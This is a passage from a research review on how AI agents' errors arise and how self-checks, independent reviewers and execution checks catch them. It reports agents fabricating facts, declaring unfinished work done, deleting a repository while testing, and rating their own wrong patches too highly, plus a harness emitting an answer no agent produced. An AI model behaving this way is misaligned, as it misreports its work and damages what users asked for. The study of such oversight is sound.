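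Wang and colleagues use made-up probabilities to show why removing errors matters. Suppose that at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of acquiring an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If agents never remove errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of removing an error at each step, about 60% survive. A system can therefore make frequent errors and still do fairly well if it corrects them quickly.

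All 95 runs failed, which makes the agents look worse at recovery than they are. When an agent acts on the evidence and removes an error, the run often succeeds and so isn't included in a collection of failures. In Rahman and colleagues' data, which include successful runs, agents completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%.

The 72% figure is still useful for designing a reviewer, since failed runs are the ones it should stop. But Wang and colleagues didn't examine successful runs in the same way, and those may also contain apparent contradictions. A reviewer that objected to every apparent contradiction might therefore reject a lot of correct work.

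### Five origins of "incorrect verification"

The same 95 runs also received MAST labels for their symptoms. The label "Incorrect verification" applied to 44 of them, and the failures in those 44 runs had five different kinds of origin.

| Kind of origin | All 95 runs | Runs with "incorrect verification" | What a reviewer would have had to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 40 | 16 | The choice itself, and the information available when the agent made it |
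| Fabrication | 25 | 16 | The source of the claim, such as a tool result that should exist |
| Misread observation | 10 | 4 | The original page, file or tool result, beside the agent's account of it |
| Corrupted handoff | 8 | 6 | The user's request, beside the task that the team received |
| Defective brief | 4 | 2 | Something outside the brief, such as the user's intention |
| Faulty tool, interface or outside system | 8 | 0 | The tool's actual behaviour |

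The fourth column shows why the instruction "improve the verifier" is imprecise. A reviewer that recalculates an answer from the creator's notes could catch some wrong decisions, but it would accept a fabricated number in those notes. If a corrupted handoff had changed the question, the reviewer might confirm a correct answer to the changed version.

The label also gives little help in guessing a failure's origin. Wrong decisions started 42% of all failures, and fabrications started 26%. Among failures with this label, each started 36%. An engineer's best single guess without the label is a wrong decision, and knowing the label doesn't make any other guess better.

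This result is partly due to how broadly the labels apply. Each run received 2.9 labels on average, and this label covered almost half the sample, so it was bound to include failures with various origins. But rarer labels also included failures with different origins. The ten most common MAST modes each covered between 4 and 11 combinations of the activity under way and the kind of information that went wrong. Step repetition, for example, could start with a bad plan, a made-up fact or a misread page.

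Rahman and colleagues found a similar gap between symptoms and origins in single agents. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them followed from an earlier error. The failures usually started with faulty reasoning or planning. People located the mistakes, but a model labeled which ones were origins, and a second model's labels matched the first's only moderately (kappa 0.64).

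### Which controls could have reached the errors

For each run, Wang and colleagues recorded which controls could have both detected the error and acted on the affected part of the system. They also marked the most direct of these.

| Control | What it does | Could have reached | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Reads the evidence that the creator didn't use | 70 runs (74%) | 11 runs |
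| Task contract | Fixes the goal, limits and required evidence at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Re-checking the environment | Confirms a belief against the actual page, file or system before an agent relies on it | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Stall rule | Stops a run that is repeating itself or making no progress | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Provenance | Requires a source for every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | Asks a person to inspect or approve the work | 31 (33%) | 0 |
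| Runtime policy | Blocks actions that break a fixed rule | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | Run the work against known requirements | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Coordination protocol | Enforces rules for messages, ownership and handoffs | 18 (19%) | 4 |

The independent judge has the widest reach, but it ranks fifth by the number of runs for which it is the most direct control. Provenance ranks first with 20 runs, most of them fabrications. Requiring agents to give a source for every claim they store would stop a made-up fact before other agents build on it. A judge might catch the same fact later, but the system would then have to redo any work that depended on it.

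Provenance rules also have limits. A claim based on a misread web page still has a source, so it would pass unless something compared it with the page. The rules could block true claims that the model makes without a source. The study doesn't estimate how often any of these controls would reject correct work.

The judge's 74% depends heavily on Wang and colleagues' assumption that the judge reads the unused evidence, which existed in 72% of the runs. A reviewer that sees only the creator's summary could probably catch far fewer errors, even with a better model. The figure therefore supports giving reviewers access to tool results and original sources, not just adding a second agent.

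Restoring the agent's own state to before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan, brief or stopping rule, so the restored agent would have made the same error again. Restoring also helps only if something detects the error first, which probably explains why the annotations list checkpoints as a control that could have helped in only one run.

### Runs that the surrounding software ended

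Some runs ended because of the harness, the program around the model that builds its context, calls its tools and tracks its progress. In 26 of the 58 long Who&When runs, the model provider's content filter rejected one of the orchestrator's requests and the orchestrator crashed. In 25 of these, the experiment script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Wang and colleagues found the crashes by searching the raw text of all 184 runs, so this result doesn't depend on their annotations. None of the short runs had this problem.

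Who&When attributes 4 of the 25 failures to the orchestrator and the other 21 to other agents, most often the web surfer. Those labels may be right, since the blamed agent may have made a serious mistake before the crash, but without the crash the run might have recovered. Attribution scores on the long runs are hard to interpret because naming one agent and one step can't fully describe how almost half of them ended.

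The first repair for this failure is to make the software report a crash instead of returning a made-up answer. A final reviewer could also reject an answer that doesn't come from any recorded step, provided the harness calls the reviewer after a crash.

### How reliable the tracing is

Claude, a language model, made all the annotations in Wang and colleagues' study, with a separate instance reading each trace. Wang and colleagues report no agreement figure between human annotators, and say a human check would probably change some of the labels for kind of origin, which were the hardest to assign. Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 records.

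The comparison with Who&When's human labels is somewhat reassuring, since Claude placed the origin within one step of the labeled decisive step in 59% of runs, though in only 45% of the long ones. Wang and colleagues also count an earlier origin as compatible with the human label. An annotator that always chose the first step would always pass that test, so the test can't show whether Claude placed the origins too early.

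The runs are a narrow sample, limited to question answering and programming in sandboxes. In 92 of them, no action affected a shared or outside system, so mistaken payments, deleted records and sent emails are missing. A control applied before an action takes effect might matter more for such actions. Who&When is also more than a year old, so newer agents may make a different mix of errors.

Claude judged the reach of each control from finished traces. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the tasks with any of the controls added. A judge with the right evidence could still ignore it, as the agents in these runs did.

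Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object more generally that someone reading a finished transcript can see that an error came before a failure but can't establish that it caused the failure. They want researchers to restore the system to the moment in question, change only the suspected part of the history and let the agent continue. The replays by Huang and colleagues, who corrected one step and reran the rest, come closer to this standard than labels do. Several attribution tools also intervene in this way, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported how closely its restored runs matched the originals.

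Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored exact copies and continued them with a fixed program instead of a model. With a 5% rate of tool failure, 9 of the 24 copies behaved differently from the original run, and with a 20% rate, 20 did. The saved files left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and once that was restored too, all 24 matched. The mismatches never changed the final result in this test, but their effect on a real agent is still unmeasured.

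## Does a separate reviewer catch more than the agent checking its own work?

Wang and colleagues estimated that an independent judge could have caught 74% of the errors in their failed runs, but they didn't test one. Having the creator check its own work takes less work because it already has the task, the files and the reasons for each choice in its context. A separate reviewer has to work these out again, but it starts without the creator's assumptions. This helps because a creator that has misread the request will probably write tests that agree with its misreading.

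### Errors a model overlooks because they are its own

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same wrong answer either in the user's message or as the start of the model's own reply. The questions ranged from trivial ones to multi-step maths problems. Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as 1 − a ÷ b, where a is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer when the error is in its own reply, and b is the same share when the error is in the user's message. The average blind spot across 14 open models was 64.5%. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message would have this blind spot if it recovered from only 28.4% of errors in its own reply.

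The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, so it doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors came from the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, whoever seemed to have made them.

The 14 models also did not reason at length before answering. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot, so this form of the problem mostly affects older models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the non-reasoning models' blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to these models' training examples, which almost never include a mistake followed by a correction.

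*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in agents. The study compared leaving a wrong claim only in the agent's reasoning with also repeating it word for word, labelled as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, the most effective label significantly raised the share of runs in which the agent explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. The two reasoning models gained much less. Agents that didn't reject the claim often reached the right answer anyway, so the relabelling mainly affected whether agents reported the error.

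The experiment most relevant to code review is in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), where models wrote patches for SWE-bench issues and rated their correctness from 0 to 10. When a model rated its patches in a new conversation, a patch that passed the tests had about a 99% chance of outscoring one that failed. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch one turn after writing it, and to 89% when it did so in the same reply. The ratings rose most for wrong patches. In one test with insecure code, rating in the same conversation made approval five times as likely.

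The bias depended mainly on whether the patch appeared in the model's own part of the conversation. Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference. This suggests that a fresh context can help even when the reviewer is the same model. Giving reasoning models more room to think didn't reliably reduce the bias, so it is harder to dismiss as a weakness of older models.

The models in these experiments judged text without running anything. A coding agent can run its work, and a crash is good evidence of a fault whoever wrote the code.

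### How well terminal agents check their own work

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied agents that work through a command line. They ran ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, three times on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Three models acting as judges read each trace and marked the first point at which a complete solution existed. The researchers then replayed the commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official grader to see whether the solution was correct before the agent started checking it.

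| Measure | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the first check exposed an error | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Correct solutions that passed the first check | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
| Solutions that were correct, among those that passed | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
| Exposed errors that the agent went on to repair | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

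The agents almost never skipped the check, so reminding them to check would have helped little. When a check reported an error, it was right 92.7% of the time. But a solution that passed its creator's first check was correct only about half the time.

Stronger models caught a smaller share of their own errors. GPT-5.5's first check caught 49.6% of its wrong solutions, while the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B caught 69.8%, probably because GPT-5.5's errors were subtler. GPT-5.5 then repaired 75.5% of the errors it had caught, but Qwen3.5-9B repaired only 23.7%.

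The best case for self-checks comes from the same data, where average accuracy rose from 31.9% at the first complete solution to 57.3% at the end of the run with no reviewer involved. A separate reviewer normally sees the work only after the creator has finished these checks, so it can only improve on that final version.

The 61.4% figure probably understates what agents eventually catch, because it covers only the first round of checks. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose by 29 points, but repairs of errors exposed in that round account for only about 19 of them. Later checks probably account for some of the other 10. The figure may also overstate what agents notice in the first round, because the judges counted an error as exposed if it appeared in the output, even if the agent didn't notice it at first. In a test on 20 traces, individual judges matched human-corrected labels 77% to 87% of the time.

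Training can also improve self-checks. Luo and colleagues had a smaller model write a solution and GLM-5.2 check and repair it, then trained the smaller model on GLM-5.2's checks and repairs. This raised the scores of three Qwen3.5 models by 9.7 to 16.9 points, partly because their first solutions improved too.

An agent can also introduce mistakes when it checks its own work. In *SIRIS* (2026), models decided whether recommendations based on a flawed simulation still held, and then reviewed their decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15, a net gain of only two.

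### Seventeen designs compared

Zhang and colleagues directly compared self-checks with review by a separate critic, which worked in a fresh context and was not allowed to edit the work. They tested 17 designs with seven coding models: Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.7-Code and MiniMax-M2.5. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheaper model.

The designs form four layers. Initial instructions tell the agent to run its work and read the result. Reminders repeat this advice after the agent edits files. Completion gates send the agent back to work when it tries to finish or, in some versions, when it has used 80% of its time. Three of the eight gates tell the agent that an automated check found the task incomplete, although no check took place. In the fourth layer, the critic tests the finished work and returns any objections for the creator to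 fix.

The two coding benchmarks were Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, with about 30 tasks from each and three attempts per task. The third benchmark, VisualBench, has 18 tasks, such as building a playable game or an animated poster. People compared each VisualBench result with one made without the added check, not knowing which was which. The VisualBench score is the difference, in percentage points, between how often they preferred each version.

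| Layer | Terminal-Bench: gain in points | Cost | SWE-bench Verified: gain in points | Cost | VisualBench: net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions (2 designs) | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94× | −3.2 |
| Reminders (3) | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89× | −3.2 |
| Completion gates (8) | +0.7 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76× for rejections | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56× for rejections | +2.7 |
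| Independent review (4) | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04× | +13.2 to +23.8 |

The gains are averages over the seven models. Without any added check, the models solved about 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench tasks. The researchers chose tasks partly by how often models already solved them, so the gains may not carry over to the full benchmarks.

On SWE-bench, the best gate gained 6.2 points and the best review gained 6.6. That gate, one of the false rejections, raised the cost by about half. Averaged over both coding benchmarks, it gained 6.1 points and the four review designs gained between 5.5 and 7.3, so a developer who happened to pick this gate would have lost little accuracy.

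But nobody could have known in advance which gate would do best. The eight gates gained an average of 3.6 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.6 on SWE-bench, about half as much as the reviews (7.7 and 5.4). Review cost less partly because the critic's input tokens were a sixth of the price of the two Qwen creators', so a more expensive critic would reduce the savings.

The VisualBench average needs more caution because one model, Qwen3.8-Max, accounts for much of it. Raters preferred that model's reviewed work by 71 to 92 points, depending on the design. For the other six models, the average preference was only about 4 to 13 points. Review still did better than the tested self-checks for most models.

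Zhang and colleagues also varied what the critic could read. Critics that saw the creator's whole session did better on Terminal-Bench than those that saw only its changes, but worse on VisualBench and no better overall on SWE-bench. They also cost 29% to 43% more to run on the coding tasks.

### Two faults that the critic found

One task was to write a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, that found dates in log lines that also contained an IP address. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern that worked only when the address came before the date, tested it, and declared the task finished. The critic tried the line "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1", and the pattern found nothing. MiniMax's first correction also failed, but after some debugging it produced a pattern that passed the grader. In a run without review, MiniMax wrote a pattern that passed all 39 of its final tests but failed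 the grader.

The other task was to rewrite an old COBOL program in Python. Qwen3.7-Max's version handled the valid and invalid transactions that the agent tried. The critic ran both programs on a transaction that made a balance negative. The Python version wrote a minus sign, which COBOL's unsigned number field leaves out, so the record was one character too long. Qwen reproduced the difference, fixed the format and passed. Without review, it again declared success after its own comparisons, and the grader rejected the work.

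Both cases fit MAST's "incorrect verification", because the creators tested their work inadequately. The original errors would probably count as wrong decisions in Wang and colleagues' classification. MiniMax added a condition about word order that the task didn't contain, and Qwen chose the wrong way to write a negative balance, although each had what it needed to get this right.

Weak tests like these are common in failures by coding agents. In *CLI-Universe* (2026), a model labelled failed Terminal-Bench runs by main cause and attributed 36% of Claude Opus's failures to weak verification. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) lists shallow validation and misread root causes as the dominant failures on SWE-bench.

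MiniMax also found the regex fault without a critic, in a run where a gate returned its work with a message that an automated check had found it incomplete. No check had taken place, but the work was faulty. MiniMax ran 26 more tests, all of which passed, before it found the fault by trying a line with the date first. So the creator could find the fault itself, but it needed prompting to keep looking. The critic gave a specific failing example, and it can accept correct work.

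Self-checks sometimes damaged the work. On a task to set up a web server that publishes files from a code repository, Qwen3.7-Max deleted the repository to prepare for another test. This removed the script that published the files, and the run failed even though the agent rebuilt the repository. After a gate sent it back on the same task, Kimi-K2.7-Code left its test content in the published branches and failed. The critic's instructions forbid it to change the work, so it can't cause this kind of accident as long as it obeys them.

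### Extra rounds and extra critics

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the review on Terminal-Bench in two ways. The first added rounds, in which the creator revised its work and the critic checked the new version against its earlier checklist. The second added critics, with several instances of the critic judging the same version separately and the creator receiving all their objections together.

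| Review | Tasks solved | Total cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

The second round added almost three points, and the next two together added half a point. How quickly such gains shrink depends on how often the reviews miss the same errors. Four critics did nearly as well as four rounds and cost 19% less. The critics cost roughly $0.14 per attempt either way, but extra rounds require the creator to run more often.

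The averages combine models with very different results. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. Kimi's drop amounts to about two attempts and could easily be chance.

### Where review did not help

On one task, GLM-5.2 had to write code that runs several jobs at once and lets them clean up if the user cancels. Its own test showed that the cleanup wasn't running, and GLM changed the code. The critic confirmed that the cleanup still didn't finish, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before GLM could complete a repair. *ReTerm* (2026) wouldn't count this as a verification error, because its definition covers checks that are absent, inadequate or misread, not faults that an agent finds but fails to fix. An earlier review might have saved this run by leaving more time for repairs, but a better reviewer would not have.

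Some creators gained little on average. Across the four review designs, DeepSeek V4-Flash gained 3 points on Terminal-Bench and nothing on SWE-bench.

Review can also make correct work worse. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a task that asked for one new option in astropy, a Python library for astronomy. Without review, the coding agent wrote a 24-line patch that passed the tests. When a reviewer was added, it asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. The coding agent changed the code to cover this case, which the task hadn't mentioned, and the longer patch failed the tests.

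Reviewing more steps doesn't necessarily help either. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) trained a small separate model to compare possible next actions during a run. It intervened at only 3.4% of steps and raised MiniMax-M2.7's score on SWE-bench Verified from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 1.09 times the cost. Checking every step cost much more without consistent gains.

### What else differed between the critic and the creator

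In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the critic had a fresh context and was always a different model from the creator. It also had much more detailed instructions than the self-checking agents, which had a few sentences at most. The critic had to list every requirement with a weight, work out the expected results independently and accept only what it had seen working. Some of its advantage may therefore come from better instructions, which a developer could also give to the creator.

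The study doesn't test review by the creator's own model in a fresh context, so it can't separate the effect of the context from that of the model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) notes that earlier review systems typically have the same gap, because they change the context or the roles but keep a single model.

If models from one family tend to miss the same errors, a Qwen critic should help the two Qwen creators less than the other five. The average gains below, in points, are a partial test of this.

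| Benchmark and type of check | Two Qwen creators | Five other creators |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, completion gates | +9.5 | +1.4 |
| Terminal-Bench, independent review | +12.6 | +5.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, completion gates | 0.0 | +3.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, independent review | +2.6 | +6.5 |

On Terminal-Bench, the Qwen creators gained more than twice as much from review as the others. But they also gained far more from checking their own work, so they probably just had more errors that were easy to fix. On SWE-bench, the other creators gained more from review, largely because Kimi gained 17 points.

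A fairer measure is how much review adds beyond the gates. On Terminal-Bench, it added 3.1 points for the Qwen creators and 4.3 for the others, and on SWE-bench it added 2.6 and 2.9. The Qwen creators may have gained slightly less because they share a model family with the critic, but differences this small could be chance with so few models and tasks.

Qiu and Gill used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in every role on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. It solved 77% of them whether it had no review, criticised its own code or had one separate reviewer. With two separate reviewers, it solved 75%. Only more elaborate arrangements improved the score. The best reached 87% by having a second agent challenge the reviewer's findings before the agent that wrote the code saw them.

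This is the clearest evidence that a separate reviewer isn't enough by itself. It is consistent with the gains Zhang and colleagues found, because the two reviewers worked differently. The reviewer in the LiveCodeBench test read the code and apparently couldn't run it, whereas the other critic caught the regex and COBOL faults by running the creator's work on inputs the creator hadn't tried.

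## What has to differ between creator and reviewer

Zhang and colleagues' critic differed from the creators in context, model and evidence all at once, but each difference should help catch different errors. A reviewer with a fresh context doesn't see the reasoning that misled the creator. A different model may contain knowledge that the creator's model lacks. Running the work can produce evidence against a conclusion that both the creator and the reviewer reached.

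### A fresh session and a second model

In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (October 2026), Song Tae-Eun tried to separate the effect of the context from that of the model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short works in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each work, 150 in all. Reviewers examined every work three times under each of ten conditions, for a total of 900 sessions, and a program matched their findings to the planted errors. The prompt asked the reviewers to look for errors but didn't ask them to run anything.

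| Reviewer | F1 with the work alone | F1 with the work and the original request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session (self-check) | – | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |

The fresh session beat the self-check by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). A fresh session that also received the original request, which the self-checking model already had in its conversation, scored lower than the self-check. GPT-5.4 did best, but its lead over the fresh Claude session wasn't significant either.

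This is only weak evidence against fresh contexts. Claude planted the errors after writing the works, so the original conversation probably contained no reasoning in favour of the errors, and starting a new session removed little that could bias the review. Khullar and colleagues found that a new conversation did help when models rated patches they had written themselves.

Pairs of reviews gave a clearer result. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%), a significant difference (p = 0.006). But on the 29 works where no session failed, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 (52.4%), a difference that could be chance. Most of the gain from mixing may therefore have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

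The detection rates for each error type fit this explanation. In these figures, the GPT and Gemini reviewers had the original request, and Claude did not.

| Type of error | Claude, fresh session | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 48% | 35% | 48% | 58% |
| Internal contradiction | 37% | 33% | 38% | 53% |
| Problem in real use | 13% | 9% | 9% | 26% |
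| Something a reader could misunderstand | 19% | 7% | 16% | 34% |
| Something missing | 19% | 17% | 14% | 21% |

GPT-5.4 led on every type. The Gemini models also came from another developer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the fresh Claude session on only one type, by one point, and Flash beat it on none.

Ability doesn't fully explain the results, though. On the tutorials, all six conditions with an outside model, including the weak Flash, had higher F1 scores (30.1% to 42.1%) than all four conditions with Claude (17.4% to 24.5%). On code, the fresh Claude session scored highest, at 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test these differences for significance. Of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms, 187 appeared to come from gaps in their own knowledge, and most of these were claims that a tool or feature in Claude's work didn't exist.

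The study's main weakness is its records of Claude's reviews. A host session transcribed all 360 reviews into files and kept no raw output. For one run of self-checks, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song excluded that run and treats the others as unverified. The self-check scored 24.5% with the run included, and excluding it cut the fresh session's lead over the self-check from 4.1 points to 1.5.

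Other flaws could favour either side. The matching program looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have missed some correct findings. It could also count a finding as correct if it named the right line but described the wrong problem. GPT-5.4 ran through a coding tool that can read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. Song repeated the comparison of pairs on an older public dataset and found no detectable difference between mixed and same-model pairs.

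### Errors that different models share

Planted errors can't show whether a model overlooks the mistakes it makes naturally. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with six small open models that answered questions about medical images. When the models judged their own answers in a fresh context, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, although the prompt didn't reveal which model had made them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was, Jin and colleagues estimated that the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for a model's own errors.

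Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that a reviewer helps more when it is a different model from the creator. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of questions and measured each verifier's gain, which is the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a model gets 60% of questions right, and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

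Other factors may explain part of this pattern. Models trained to reason already check themselves as they work (Qwen3 did so in 96% of its answers), which leaves less for an added self-check to find. When a strong model checks models from other families, those models also tend to be weaker, and their errors are easier to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check each other's maths, and all three found errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest. Gemini and GPT-5 both did worst at finding errors in Gemini's work, so Gemini's difficulty with its own errors may be due to how hard they were to find rather than a blind spot.

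A second model can catch a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a four-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have agreed 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-choice questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

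Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. One wrong option may be more plausible than the rest, and where the answer key is wrong, the best models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. The agreement still matters for review. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct.

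Newer models share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Changing the provider made little difference. Pairs of frontier models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, and pairs of Gemini models 0.40. The errors of frontier models and small open ones were almost unrelated (0.07), but the small models were right only 66% of the time, so they would make poor reviewers on their own. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

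By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found little overlap between the errors of different models. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of whether agents' work met a list of requirements. On average, 16% of their errors overlapped on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. If overlap here means the share of two judges' combined errors that both make, the figure for the three judges in Hossain and colleagues' test would be roughly 42%. Differences in strictness may explain some of the gap. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, and a strict judge and a lenient one will make errors on different items even if they have the same knowledge.

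### Running the work instead of reading it

A reviewer that reads the same material as the creator has to solve much of the same problem again. When Jin and colleagues had models answer a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, the models gave the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time.

A narrower check worked better. The model compared its answer with a rival answer and identified what in the image would decide between them. A new session then looked only for that. If the answers named different lungs, the new session would only have to report the side. This check caught 24% of the wrong answers the model had accepted and overturned 12% of the correct ones. The model was the same throughout, so the improvement came from looking for something specific.

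A reviewer of code can go further by running it, which produces information that isn't in the text. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) distinguishes checks that execute code from checks that only read it. Execution may need a separate setup for each task, and its tests can be brittle. Reading takes fewer resources but is less reliable, and superficial features such as style can sway the result. In one example from *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a patch for astropy included a malformed line that made the code fail on import. A model that only read the patch gave it 0.943, close to the top score. Even a simple syntax checker, which doesn't run the code, could have found the bad line.

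Reviewers that can run code often don't. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), code-review agents spent 75% of their steps reading and searching and only 8% running anything. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition. The reviewers read what the condition was meant to do in a code comment and the change description, and took this as evidence that it worked.

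*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) asks when a weaker model can judge a stronger agent's patches. The reviewer's size didn't consistently predict how well it judged them. When reviewers received unchecked structured evidence, they caught more defects in GPT-5.4's patches but also rejected more patches that were correct. Results from the official tests showed how well a weak reviewer could do with decisive evidence, but those tests aren't available in everyday use.

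A model can write tests instead, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that generated tests can repeat the mistake in the code. Guo and colleagues therefore kept only generated tests that failed on the code before the patch, since a test that already passed would be weak evidence that the patch added the missing behaviour. These checks left many cases undecided. Those cases went to the reviewer and accounted for most of the false rejects.

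Extra material also doesn't help if the reviewer fails to use it. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in research papers and gave the papers to two older open models. The models caught 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check numbers and figures. They caught fewer when they received the papers' figures along with the text, and they never reliably checked a claim about a figure against the figure.

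### Verification loops in a business agent

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) studies a commercial AI analyst built around verification loops. In each loop, the system takes an action, observes the result by a different route, compares it with what the user asked for, and corrects any discrepancy.

In the spreadsheet version, Claude Opus 4.6 writes formulas with a tool that doesn't calculate them, so Claude can't see their values. The office program LibreOffice recalculates the file, and separate code reads the values back. A small model trained for this job compares the values with the task, and Claude repairs any error the small model reports.

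The loop ran on 397 of 400 benchmark tasks, and 40 of the resulting spreadsheets contained errors. The small model flagged 8 of the 40 and none of the 357 correct ones. Claude repaired 6, which raised the share of tasks solved from 89.75% to 91.25%. The whole system scored 11 points higher than the bare model, so most of the improvement came from prompts and other structure.

A loop like this helps only if it repairs more work than it breaks. Dastidar writes this as (1 − p)cr > pfb. Here p is the share of work that is correct before the check, c is the share of errors caught, r is the share of caught errors repaired, f is the false-alarm rate, and b is the share of false alarms that lead the agent to damage correct work. For the spreadsheets, the left side was about 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.015, which matches the gain of 1.5 points. There were no false alarms, so the right side was zero. If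 half of all false alarms had damaged correct work, a false-alarm rate of 3.3% would have cancelled the gain.

The small model missed 32 of the 40 errors even with the recalculated values. Recalculation can show that a cell contains $50,000, but not that the owner wanted refunds excluded.

The choice of model to compare the values also mattered. When Claude, which had written the spreadsheets, did the comparison itself, the number of rescued tasks fell from 6 to 2. The evidence was the same both times, so something about the reviewer made the difference. It might have been the small model's independence or its special training, and the company didn't test a general-purpose model from another provider to separate the two. The result comes from a single run of the vendor's own product, and the difference is four tasks.

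### Rules and a model checker in radiology

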